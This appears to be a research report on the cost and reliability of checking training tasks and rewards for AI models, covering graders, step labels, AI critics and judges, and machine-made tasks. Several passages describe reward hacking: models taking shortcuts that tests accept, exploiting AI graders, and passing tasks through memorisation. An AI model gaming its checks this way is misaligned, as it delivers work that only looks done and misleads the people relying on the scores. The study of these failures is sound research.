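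Solving only the questions in HLE's final set, at 2,500 hours and $100 an hour, would have cost $250,000, or half the prize fund. That would have been a manageable addition to the original review, in which reviewers probably spent between 650 and 3,250 hours on the 13,000 candidates, mostly on questions that didn't make the final set.

Adding an hour-long blind solve wouldn't have come close to doubling the labour. If an author spent four hours on a question, three five-minute reviews give a verification ratio of 0.06, and the blind solve raises it to about 0.3.

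Checking comes closer to doubling the labour in FrontierMath. Suppose an author spends 8 hours writing a problem and 8 solving it. One blind solve of 8 hours then gives a ratio of checking time to authoring time of 0.5. But if half of the attempts fail, as they did when METR timed professionals on long software tasks, each successful solution takes 16 hours and the ratio reaches 1.

### What wrong rewards do in training

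A wrong answer key in a benchmark makes a model look worse than it is. In reinforcement learning, its most common effect is probably wasted compute. If none of the model's attempts match the wrong answer, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that laboratories spend about $2,400 on computing per task. If 20% of tasks are faulty and a check catches all of them, checking saves an average of $480 per task, enough to pay an expert $100 an hour for nearly five hours. The saving is smaller if a laboratory abandons tasks after a few dozen failures, a policy that costs little but also discards valid tasks that are merely hard.

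Graders that make random mistakes also do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a grader rejects a correct attempt with probability *a* and accepts a wrong one with probability *b*. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong attempts is:

$$(1 - a) - b$$

The difference between the share of correct attempts a grader accepts and the share of wrong ones it accepts is 1 for a perfect grader. If the grader rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the difference falls to 0.7. Correct attempts still receive higher rewards on average, so training pushes the model in the right direction, but it needs roughly twice as many attempts to average out the noise (1/0.7² is about 2).

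This reasoning fails when the mistakes depend on something the model can control. If a model solves a task honestly 30% of the time and occasionally tries a shortcut that the tests always accept, the shortcut earns more than three times as much reward per attempt, so training will make it more common. A grader that is right about 99% of the model's early attempts may then be wrong about most of the later ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of reward hacking as the most important quality in a training task.

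The faults the audits found differ a great deal by this standard. A wrong HLE answer is unlikely to teach a model anything, because the model would be rewarded only if it made the same mistake as the question's author. Overly strict software tests mostly waste computing, but they can also reward memorisation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included details of the software's release notes, which mention it.

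Tests that accept incomplete work are more dangerous than overly strict ones, because stopping early is easy to learn and works on many tasks. If SWE-Bench Pro were training data, the 9.4% of tasks with this problem would probably do more harm than the larger number with overly strict tests. An audit of failed attempts would also miss these lenient tests.

### Experiments with wrong rewards and labels

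Some experiments seem to suggest that correct rewards hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points. The score rose by about 24 points when they rewarded the model for matching incorrect answers, and by about 29 when they rewarded it for matching correct ones.

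The same treatment often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out abilities Qwen already had, including a habit of writing code as it reasoned. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that Qwen had probably seen many of the test problems during pretraining. With newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably helped.

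Laboratories buy expert tasks to teach models to do things they can't yet do, so the second result is probably the better guide. Random rewards can strengthen a habit that a model already has, but it can't learn from them which of two unfamiliar financial models is right.

Experiments with supervised training, where a model learns to copy labels, show more clearly when errors cancel out. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on multiple-choice questions labelled by three simulated annotators, one right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Only one annotator labelled each question, so about 37% of the labels were correct.

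On a set of four-option questions, their largest model still scored 61%, compared with 72% when every label was correct. The wrong labels were spread evenly over three options, so each wrong option got about 21% of the labels and the right answer was still the most common. On two-option questions, all the wrong labels fell on the same answer and outnumbered the correct ones, so the model learned to choose the wrong answer. It scored 26%, compared with 78% with perfect labels and 50% for guessing.

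Ghiasvand and colleagues' method, REALM, estimates each annotator's reliability while the model trains. It assumes that the chance of an annotator giving a particular label is:

$$\text{chance of the label} = r \times m + (1 - r) \times \frac{1}{K}$$

Here *m* is the probability the model gives that label, *K* is the number of options, and *r* is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for a perfect expert. If an annotator's labels often conflict with what the model has learned from everyone else, the estimate of *r* falls and their labels count for less. On the two-option questions, this raised the score from 26% to 76%.

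REALM also worked with real annotators. On Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not, it raised a model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% with a single label per comment. Majority voting was sometimes worse than no quality control. At recognising toxic comments, a model of the same size scored 66.6% after training on majority votes and 70.8% after training on all the separate labels. Most projects would see smaller gains from REALM, because Ghiasvand and colleagues deliberately combined the most and least reliable annotators. On a dataset labelled by trained, similarly reliable annotators, REALM made almost no difference.

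REALM needs a fixed set of possible answers and enough labels from each person to estimate how reliable that person is. An expert who writes 20 original problems provides neither, and may be excellent overall but wrong about two of them. Somebody else still has to work through the problems to find those two.

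## Experiments that make human checking cheaper

Checking a long piece of work usually means going through all of it. Researchers have tried to reduce this labour while leaving the judgement to people, mainly by giving them less to read or helping them find mistakes faster. Some reported savings are very large, but most of the experiments used tasks that take minutes, so the savings may not carry over to work that takes a day.

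### Judging a book a page at a time

The clearest exception is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. To judge such a summary properly, a person has to read the book, which took the project's labellers more than 12 hours on average. The project avoided most of this reading by splitting the task.

Software cut each book into about 200 passages of a page or two, and the model summarised each one. The software then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This produced about 20 summaries of longer stretches of the book, and it usually took two more rounds to produce a summary of the whole book.

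Labellers wrote some summaries for the model to imitate and, in other cases, chose the better of two model summaries, much as labellers did for InstructGPT. They did this at every level of the tree, but read only the text the model had been given, either a short passage or a page of summaries from the level below.

One of these tasks generally took 10 to 15 minutes, whereas reading and summarising a book took over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long. Wu and colleagues calculate that people could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the time they spent producing 100,000 of the labels.

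Splitting the task saved labour only because people labelled a sample of the parts and relied on the model to apply what it learned to the rest. A labeller took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 to summarise it, so doing both for all 200 passages of a book would take over 21 hours, longer than reading the book. Even models trained only on the first branch of each tree, which covers the opening of the book, summarised whole books about as well as models trained on every part.

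The figure of 50 also depends on each reader producing only one label per book. In the final test, two labellers read each of 40 books and rated at least 18 model summaries of it, so 12 hours of reading came to 40 minutes per judgement. But a model probably learns less from 18 judgements about one book than from judgements about 18 different books. The test itself took about 960 hours of reading, because checking whether the quicker labels had worked required some labels from people who had read the whole book.

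Comparing summaries saved further time. Labellers usually made three comparisons after reading a passage once, so each comparison took about 1.8 minutes, while reading a passage and writing a summary took 6.5 minutes. Once the project had 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, making more comparisons was a much better use of labellers' time than writing more summaries.

### How mistakes passed between levels

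Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human summaries. Scores for whole books were lower than those for any single level of the tree, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next.

Labellers couldn't correct this, because Wu and colleagues asked them to judge each summary only against the text it was made from. If a lower summary got the plot wrong, a higher summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A labeller shown the same passage could easily have agreed.

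Other faults came from what the lower summaries left out. A detail that matters only at the end of a mystery may seem too minor to include in a summary of the page where it appears. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Bad summaries also made the labels less reliable, because labellers agreed less often when the text they were judging from was incoherent. This may be one reason training on the upper levels didn't improve the results. Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers consult the original book when something looks wrong, which would catch some of these mistakes but use up some of the time saved.

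A novel is also easier to split than many office tasks. Most pages of a novel make some sense on their own, but in a financial model one bad assumption about growth can affect every sheet, and a reviewer who sees only one sheet can't notice it.

### Marking the steps of a solution

Solutions to maths problems already come in steps, which let Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compare process supervision with outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some of their models learned only from whether the final answer was right. Others imitated full solutions written by people, and some of these also used a reward model trained on human judgements of each step.

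To label the steps, an annotator looked at the problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every later one as incorrect, so the annotator could label a whole solution with one mark. The final training set had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution.

This design saves reading, because an annotator can stop at the first mistake. If each step independently has a chance *e* of containing one, the average number of steps an annotator reads in an *n*-step solution is:

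$$\frac{1 - (1-e)^n}{e}$$

With a 5% error rate, an annotator would read about 18 steps of a 50-step solution. The saving disappears as models make fewer mistakes.

Uesato and colleagues did much of their quality control when choosing annotators. Candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed, and only 21 of 91 candidates passed. The researchers had a second person label 20% of the training problems. Four annotators agreed with others on these problems less than 75% of the time, and excluding their work removed 21% of the data. Leaving aside the entrance test, the verification ratio was about 0.2 and the yield was 79%, so each usable label took the work of about 1.5 labels.

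The table gives two error rates for the main approaches. The last column shows how many of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a mistake in an intermediate step.

| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
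| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the process had little effect on how often the models got the right answer, but a large effect on their reasoning. One model trained on final answers correctly calculated how many face masks somebody uses in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that there are "2 days in a day".

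However, most of the improvement in reasoning came from the written solutions. Training the reward model on human step labels instead of final answers reduced faulty reasoning only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the measurement uncertainty. The reward model trained on final answers had largely learned to judge steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

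Uesato and colleagues think this happened because a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. It also helps that wrong steps in maths rarely lead to right answers. They expect outcomes to be a worse guide in other fields. An invented sales figure, for instance, may make a business report more persuasive.

Even in grade-school maths, people found it hard to agree on which solutions had faulty reasoning when the final answer was right. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 87% of such solutions, but most of the solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

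### 800,000 step labels

A team at OpenAI got a clearer result for process supervision in 2023, using harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. The team collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in models' solutions to problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics collection, and released them as PRM800K. Process supervision did significantly better than outcome supervision, and the best process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems.

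Both projects saved labour by choosing what to label. Uesato and colleagues used only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. The OpenAI team used active learning, in which a model helps pick the most informative examples, and found that it made process supervision significantly more effective. A solution that the reward model rates highly but that reaches the wrong answer is especially useful to label, because it must contain a mistake the reward model missed.

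Step labels are expensive because someone has to read the solution, whereas software can compare a final answer with the key for almost nothing. At 30 seconds per label, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours. In return, they show where a solution went wrong. If the first mistake in an *n*-step solution is equally likely to be at any step, or not to exist, finding it provides this many bits of information:

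$$\log_2(n + 1)$$

That is about 3.5 bits for a 10-step solution and 5.7 bits for a 50-step one, while a pass or fail gives at most 1 bit. The information per solution therefore grows much more slowly than the reading time.

Step labels can still be worth the money when the alternative is many more attempts. A failed 50-step attempt doesn't show which step was at fault, so training on outcomes requires comparing many attempts to find it. Those attempts cost little for a maths problem but a lot when each one takes an hour of operating a computer. Step labels are also more valuable when there is no reliable answer key.

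In maths and programming, reasoning models released since 2025 have learned mainly from final answers that software can check, which is cheaper than having people label each step. Research on step labels has continued, but largely without human labellers. Software can estimate the quality of a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes recent work that uses formal verification tools to train judges of individual steps.

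*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can learn to exploit a reward model that judges steps, as they can any other reward model. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most of this research concerns formal reasoning, where each step is logically right or wrong. In office work, it may not be clear until much later whether an agent was right to open a particular file. The NVIDIA project described earlier still needed people to label such steps.

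### Giving reviewers an AI assistant

Reviewers can also work faster, or find more in the same time, if software points out possible mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on code produced by ChatGPT. They compared its reviews with those of contractors working alone and contractors who started from its comments.

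To find out what reviewers missed, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code in ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors could test their bugs on an AI critic, and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. Other contractors then judged the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. This is a version of the planted questions discussed earlier, but each item took skilled work to prepare.

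The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and look things up. They took about 50 minutes per review, for answers that averaged only 300 to 400 tokens. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

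CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage in that test. But judges also preferred its reviews to those of unaided contractors 63% of the time on natural mistakes, even though people had already caught these mistakes, which should have favoured the human reviewers.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, and the combined reviews fell in between. The contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

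The reviews therefore got better, but McAleese and colleagues didn't report whether they got quicker. An assistant saves time only if the searching it replaces takes longer than dismissing its false alarms. CriticGPT's standard setting produced about four comments per review. If two were false and each took 5 minutes to dismiss, they would use up 10 of the original 50 minutes. The researchers could make CriticGPT more cautious or more thorough, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

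A second experiment gives a better idea of the possible saving. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the item with its comments. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers working without CriticGPT gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless items.

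A project would need about 4 assisted reviews to find each serious problem, compared with 17 ordinary ones. If every review took 50 minutes, that would be 3.5 hours per problem instead of 14. The experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing suspicious items from the benefit of showing reviewers the comments. Some reviewers may also have accepted wrong comments.

CriticGPT helped much less on hard competition problems, where test suites established which solutions were right. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair without running either, and an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution from the model, and a single critique from a similar model rarely found the remaining bugs. This suggests that an assistant saves the least time on problems near the limit of its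 ability, where people also need the most help.

McAleese and colleagues tested only short pieces of code, not projects with several files or bugs spread over many lines, both of which are common in everyday programming. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current critic would find many more bugs, but the code it has to review is also longer and has bugs that are harder to find.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

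A project can save more by not having people check most items. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the system could also leave a question unanswered when the reward model's confidence in the best solution was low. Leaving 30% of questions unanswered cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. A project that could tolerate a 2.7% error rate might accept those answers unchecked and send only the other 30% to people.

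Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, went much further and reported results as good as full human labelling with only 6–7% of the labels. They used two collections of human preferences, one about chatbot replies and the other about summaries of Reddit posts. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those choices and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each choice.
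3. People label some of the pairs near the bottom of the ranking. Where the reward model strongly disagrees with GPT-4o, software simply reverses the choice.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the choices it is most confident about, then repeat the process.

The ranking works because GPT-4o gets most of the easy pairs right. The reward model learns the pattern behind them, and GPT-4o's mistakes tend to stand out as exceptions to it.

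On the chatbot replies, human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700 of 161,000) raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's choices to 89.6%. On the summaries, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each targeted label improved accuracy 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for the chatbot data, and 5 times as much for the summaries. Another AI model judged language models trained on the resulting data to be slightly better than models trained on the full set of human labels.

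Besides choosing the right pairs, Xu and colleagues counted each human label several times and left out many of the doubtful AI choices, because the AI's mistakes can easily outweigh a few thousand human labels. In a test with a weaker AI labeller, accuracy on the chatbot data after five rounds reached 87.7% with these adjustments but only 75.8% without them, barely above the starting point.

The experiment used no new human labels, though. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the existing collections, trained a reward model on all of them, and reversed those that contradicted its predictions. This changed 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the others. They had some reason to do this, since models trained on the corrected labels performed better. But it made the target easier for a reward model to learn, and it gave the method nearly perfect labels for the pairs that people find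 hardest, where real annotators would have made many more mistakes.

A person can judge each of these pairs in a few minutes at most, and the method needs thousands of them to learn a pattern. A laboratory with 1,000 day-long tasks would get only 60 labels from a 6% sample, probably too few to train a reward model on such varied tasks. Checking suspicious items first should still help, as it did with the supposedly flawless ChatGPT data.

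### Asking for comments as well as scores

Experts can also provide more information each time they review an output. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies work that people can judge well but only in small quantities. An expert writes detailed comments on some of a model's outputs, and a weaker AI grader learns from the comments and scores the rest. Training continues until the model starts to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and then the expert comments on new outputs to correct the grader.

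The expert in the experiments was a version of Claude Opus, standing in for a person. It supervised two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Each output was about 1,000 words. Ye and Benton first trained each model with the expert scoring every attempt, which took around 100,000 judgements, and used the result as the maximum. They then measured how much of that improvement the cheaper methods achieved:

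$$\text{share of improvement} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{starting score}}$$

| Model in training | How the grader learned from the expert | Share of improvement | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No feedback | 8% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Instructions or examples based on the comments | up to 35% | up to 50 times fewer |
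| Qwen3-8B | Further training on the comments | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B | Further training on more comments | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 | No feedback | 39% | – |
| Haiku 4.5 | A rubric based on the comments | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 | Further training on the comments | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Adding the expert's advice to the grader's instructions as a rubric helped the weaker model but not the stronger one, Haiku 4.5, which already graded fairly well with the expert's original instructions. Further training still helped both models.

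When the grader for Qwen3-8B was trained only on the expert's scores, the model learned to exploit it within about 200 training steps every time. A grader trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both. Experts might therefore be able to skip scoring, which would save a little time and remove one thing for them to disagree about.

Unlike in the other experiments, Ye and Benton found no benefit from careful selection: instructions based on outputs where the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert were no better than those based on random outputs. The instructions used only 5 to 10 examples at a time, so there was less to gain from choosing well than when thousands of labels were used to train a reward model.

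Even a tenfold reduction would leave a lot of work for a human expert. Commenting on about 10,000 plans at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours. A person would also be less consistent than Claude Opus, and two people might want different things from a story. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

The version that used written instructions also needed far more checking than teaching. A rubric drew on the expert's comments on 10 outputs, but choosing the best candidate rubric took 800 expert judgements for the stories and 960 for the research plans. Each later check for signs that the model was exploiting the grader took another 100 judgements.

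## Tests of replacing the human checker or task writer with AI

The methods in the previous section were meant to get more use out of a person's judgement. Developers have also tried to replace that judgement by having one model assess another's work or write its training tasks.

The first tests used AI to replace human preference judgments. In 2023 researchers at Google tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a variant of RLHF in which a language model, instead of a person, chooses the better of two answers. People liked the resulting summaries and chatbot replies about as much as those from models trained on human choices. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one about 67 cents.

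Choosing between two short answers is one of the easiest judgements to hand over to AI, but deciding whether an agent has properly finished a hundred-step job is much harder.

### How an AI judge reads a long record

The record of such a job consists of an instruction, a list of actions and a screenshot for each action. For AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues tested two ways of giving this record to an AI judge. A direct judge receives everything in one request, with the screenshots shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels. An agentic judge receives a folder, reads the instruction and actions from a text file, and then chooses which screenshots to open. As an agentic judge, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per record, although the median record has 121 steps. Both kinds of judge return a verdict, a confidence level, a short reason and, for failures, the type of mistake.

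A judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than guessing. A judge also needs the instruction. Without it, the model Qwen 3.6 27B rated 98.9% of recordings successful, because even the flawed ones show somebody competently doing a slightly different task.

In the item with a pentagon instead of a triangle, a judge that checks for the recolouring and the export will find both. It will catch the mistake only if it opens a picture of the canvas and compares the shape with the task's wording.

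### Similar scores, different mistakes

Lù and colleagues tested eleven models as judges. They first had three other models each judge every item eight times, and put an item in the hard set if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on valid work and on flawed work, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

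GPT-5.5 working agentically was the best judge on the hard set, where it scored 80.9%. It scored 92.6% on the easier set and about 87% overall. On the hard items, it rejected 28% of the valid work and accepted 10% of the flawed work.

What this means for training depends on how often the model in training succeeds. If a share *s* of its attempts are valid, and the judge accepts a share *v* of valid attempts and *f* of flawed ones, the share of accepted attempts that are valid is:

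$$\frac{s\,v}{s\,v + (1-s)\,f}$$

The table applies this to three judges' results on the hard set.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Valid work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Accepted work that is valid, if 50% of attempts are | The same, if 20% are | The same, if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, agentic | 80.9% | 71.8% | 10.0% | 88% | 64% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, agentic | 76.0% | 76.7% | 24.6% | 76% | 44% | 14% |
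| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 77.6% | 93.8% | 38.5% | 71% | 38% | 11% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen accepts far more work, both correct and flawed. That would be tolerable on tasks a model usually solves, but on the hard tasks that laboratories pay most for, most of the work Qwen accepted would be flawed.

Real attempts should be easier to judge than AgentHorizon's items, because its flawed ones are all near misses. Real agents also crash, stall or repeat the same steps, which a judge can spot easily. The newest models tested date from April 2026, so current ones may do better.

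Unwanted side effects were the hardest fault to identify. GPT-5.5 recognised 78% of failures to achieve the main goal, but only 24% of cases where the agent achieved the goal and also did something harmful or risky. No other agentic judge recognised more than 12% of these cases. Judges got credit only for naming the right type of mistake, so they may have rejected some of the remaining cases for another reason. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the earlier job that sent a message to the wrong Slack channel, and another that published part of a changelog nobody had asked for. It also rejected a valid job because it thought a copy of some code was in the wrong folder.

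Letting the judge choose its evidence raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered Qwen's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Qwen's balanced accuracy fell to 51.2% in a different agent program. A team therefore has to test its exact set-up against human verdicts before relying on it, and still needs people to produce those verdicts.

Each GPT-5.5 judgement cost about 40 cents, for recordings that took people about three hours to review. Judging 64 rollouts would cost about $26, compared with $12,800 for marking by hand in the earlier example. If the judge's mistakes were random, training would need about 2.6 times as many attempts as with a perfect grader (1/0.618², by the earlier calculation), but for many tasks the AI judge would still be much cheaper than human marking.

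### What 66% agreement establishes

GDPval's professional tasks produce work such as reports and slide decks, which can vary in quality without being right or wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental AI grader to compare deliverables as an expert would. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The five-point gap makes the grader look closer to an expert than it probably is. If each comparison has a right answer, and an expert is right with probability *a* and the grader with probability *g*, independently of each other, they agree with probability:

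$$ag + (1-a)(1-g)$$

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which implies that each is right about 82% of the time. The grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which implies that it is right about 75% of the time. It would then be wrong on about 25% of comparisons and an expert on about 18%, so the grader would make mistakes about 40% more often.

Guessing would produce only 50% agreement, so the grader's choices reflect much of what experts notice. With enough comparisons, it could probably tell a much better model from a worse one. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes are scattered or come from a consistent bias. Experts' preferences for long or short reports partly cancel out, while a grader biased towards long reports will favour them in every comparison. Lù and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges favour models trained on the output of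 a related model, a bias that would be hard to detect from an average.

The 66% also comes from work by models that hadn't trained against this grader, so it can't show how well the grader would resist the kind of exploitation Ye and Benton saw. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and they don't provide automatic grades for some of the 220 public tasks.

### How software writes a task

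Models can also write the tasks. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a typical pipeline. AI agents propose instructions based on realistic situations, discard poor or duplicate ones, and build a working environment and a checking script for each of the rest. Another model then attempts the task, and the agents repair any defects until it passes every check.

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, give more detail about each step. Their tasks combine several imitation online services. An agent might have to book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location. The pipeline works as follows:

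1. AI agents research real services, build a small database for each and write the tools that operate it.
2. Software finds the kinds of thing that services have in common, such as people and cities, and uses them to link operations into a plausible job.
3. The pipeline makes the records consistent, so that a hotel has the same address in the booking service and on the map.
4. It carries out the planned actions. This reference run establishes that the job is possible and what the databases should contain at the end.
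5. It writes the instruction and the rules for checking the outcome, then tests the rules on incomplete and incorrect results.
6. It resets everything, repeats the reference run and has an agent attempt the task five times. The task survives if at least two attempts succeed.

The pipeline has the answer before it writes the question, which avoids most of the work of solving a hard task. *Fisher-R1* (2026) takes this further for statistics. Its software chooses a statistical method, a sample size and an effect size, generates matching data, and describes a realistic study that the data could have come from. A program can check answers to the 8,642 resulting tasks against a key, even after the software adds missing values and impossible measurements to test whether the agent notices them.

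### Thirteen attempts for one task

Published costs for machine-made tasks vary a lot, partly because they cover different stages. CrossEnv produced 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments, using an average of about 4,000 tokens per candidate. At $5 per million tokens, that would be 2 cents per candidate, but this covers only building the environments, not turning candidates into finished tasks or checking them. Yu and colleagues trained on 2,954 tasks. Dividing the whole cost of the environments among those tasks would give about 70,000 tokens, or 35 cents, per task, before the later stages.

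Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, report the cost of the whole process of producing tasks. Their tasks put several AI agents in a simulated house, where each agent knows things the others don't and can send only a few messages. Each attempt to generate a task cost about 52 cents, and each task that passed the generation stage cost about 74 cents. Each task in the final benchmark cost about $9.70, because the team made roughly 13 attempts for every task it kept.

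That is a yield of about 8%, compared with 62% for AgentHorizon's successful recordings and 22% for the submissions to SkillsBench. Rejecting so many tasks would be too expensive for a project that paid experts. At $800 per unchecked task, as in the earlier example, the 12 tasks rejected for every one kept would cost $9,600, whereas EnactToM's rejects cost less than $10.

The filter's mistakes also matter more when the yield is low. If one candidate in 13 is good, a filter that accepts 90% of good tasks and 5% of bad ones will keep 9 good tasks and 6 bad ones out of 130 candidates, so 40% of the accepted tasks will be faulty. If human authors wrote the candidates and 80% were good, only about 1% of the tasks accepted by the same filter would be faulty.

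EnactToM's filters were probably much better than that. Software first checks that the formal goal is valid and that every object it mentions exists. Two models then score the task on eight criteria, and both must approve it. Juneja and colleagues used two because each was lenient in a different way. GPT-5.2 rarely objected when private instructions gave away the strategy, while Kimi-K2.5 accepted obstacles that made no difference to the task. Finally, agents attempt the task with all the private information revealed. Without this trial, 51% of the tasks would have been impossible even for agents that had all of that information.

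People did little of this work, but they made the automatic checks more trustworthy. Juneja and colleagues set the approval thresholds using 50 tasks they had rated by hand. They also checked a sample of 50 tasks and found that 49 required the intended depth of reasoning about what other agents know. If each of these 100 reviews took half an hour, they would add an average of 10 minutes of labour to each of the benchmark's 300 tasks.

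### When no model can solve the task

The trial runs serve as a blind solve, but they can only confirm tasks that some model can already do. Under CrossEnv's rule of two successes in five attempts, a task that the trial agent solves half the time has an 81% chance of being kept, while one it solves 3% of the time has less than a 1% chance. Yet the people Barber and Denain interviewed considered a 2–3% pass rate high enough for a useful training task. *KARL* (2026) also discards questions that its agent almost never solves, before a model checks the quality of the rest.

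A developer training a small model can show that its tasks are possible by running the trials with a larger model. A leading laboratory training its best model has no stronger model to use, so it needs another way to show this for its hardest tasks. It can construct each task from a known solution or pay an expert to solve it.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) build tasks from known solutions. They start with a working scientific or engineering program, such as one that simulates the acoustics of a room, and run it with different settings. The agent sees six of the results and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The grader tests the agent's program on three hidden cases. The original program must get full marks on these cases, so the task is possible. Another model checks that the instructions contain enough information.

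This pipeline produced 30 of the benchmark's 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of those 30, but only 13 of the 47 older tasks, nearly all of which people had designed individually. Of the 24 tasks that none of the 15 tested models solved, 20 were older ones. The two groups involve different kinds of work, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that hand-designed tasks are still better at exposing the best models' weaknesses.

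Trial runs on tasks this long are also expensive. Models worked for up to three hours, at an average cost of $48 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per attempt at list prices, before any discount for reusing earlier text. Five attempts with it would cost about $2,000, the same as the fully checked expert task in the earlier example.

### Whether models learn as much from machine-made tasks

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments on short instructions in which models trained on Unnatural Instructions, a somewhat noisy machine-generated collection, did about as well as models trained on high-quality human data.

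The evidence for long tasks is less direct. Yu and colleagues trained Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model on CrossEnv and tested it on four outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 1.7% to 10.8% on planning shopping trips, from 7.0% to 14.0% on coordinating services, and from 14.4% to 23.6% on general assistant work. It barely changed on conversations with customers, going from 11.5% to 12.3%. On most of these tests, the trained model did better than models trained on other machine-made collections, including one with four times as many examples.

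These gains show that a small model can learn something general from machine-made tasks. Yu and colleagues didn't train a model on expert tasks for comparison, so we can't tell whether it would have learned more from those. CrossEnv's training tasks also need at most 14 actions, far fewer than in a typical AgentHorizon recording.

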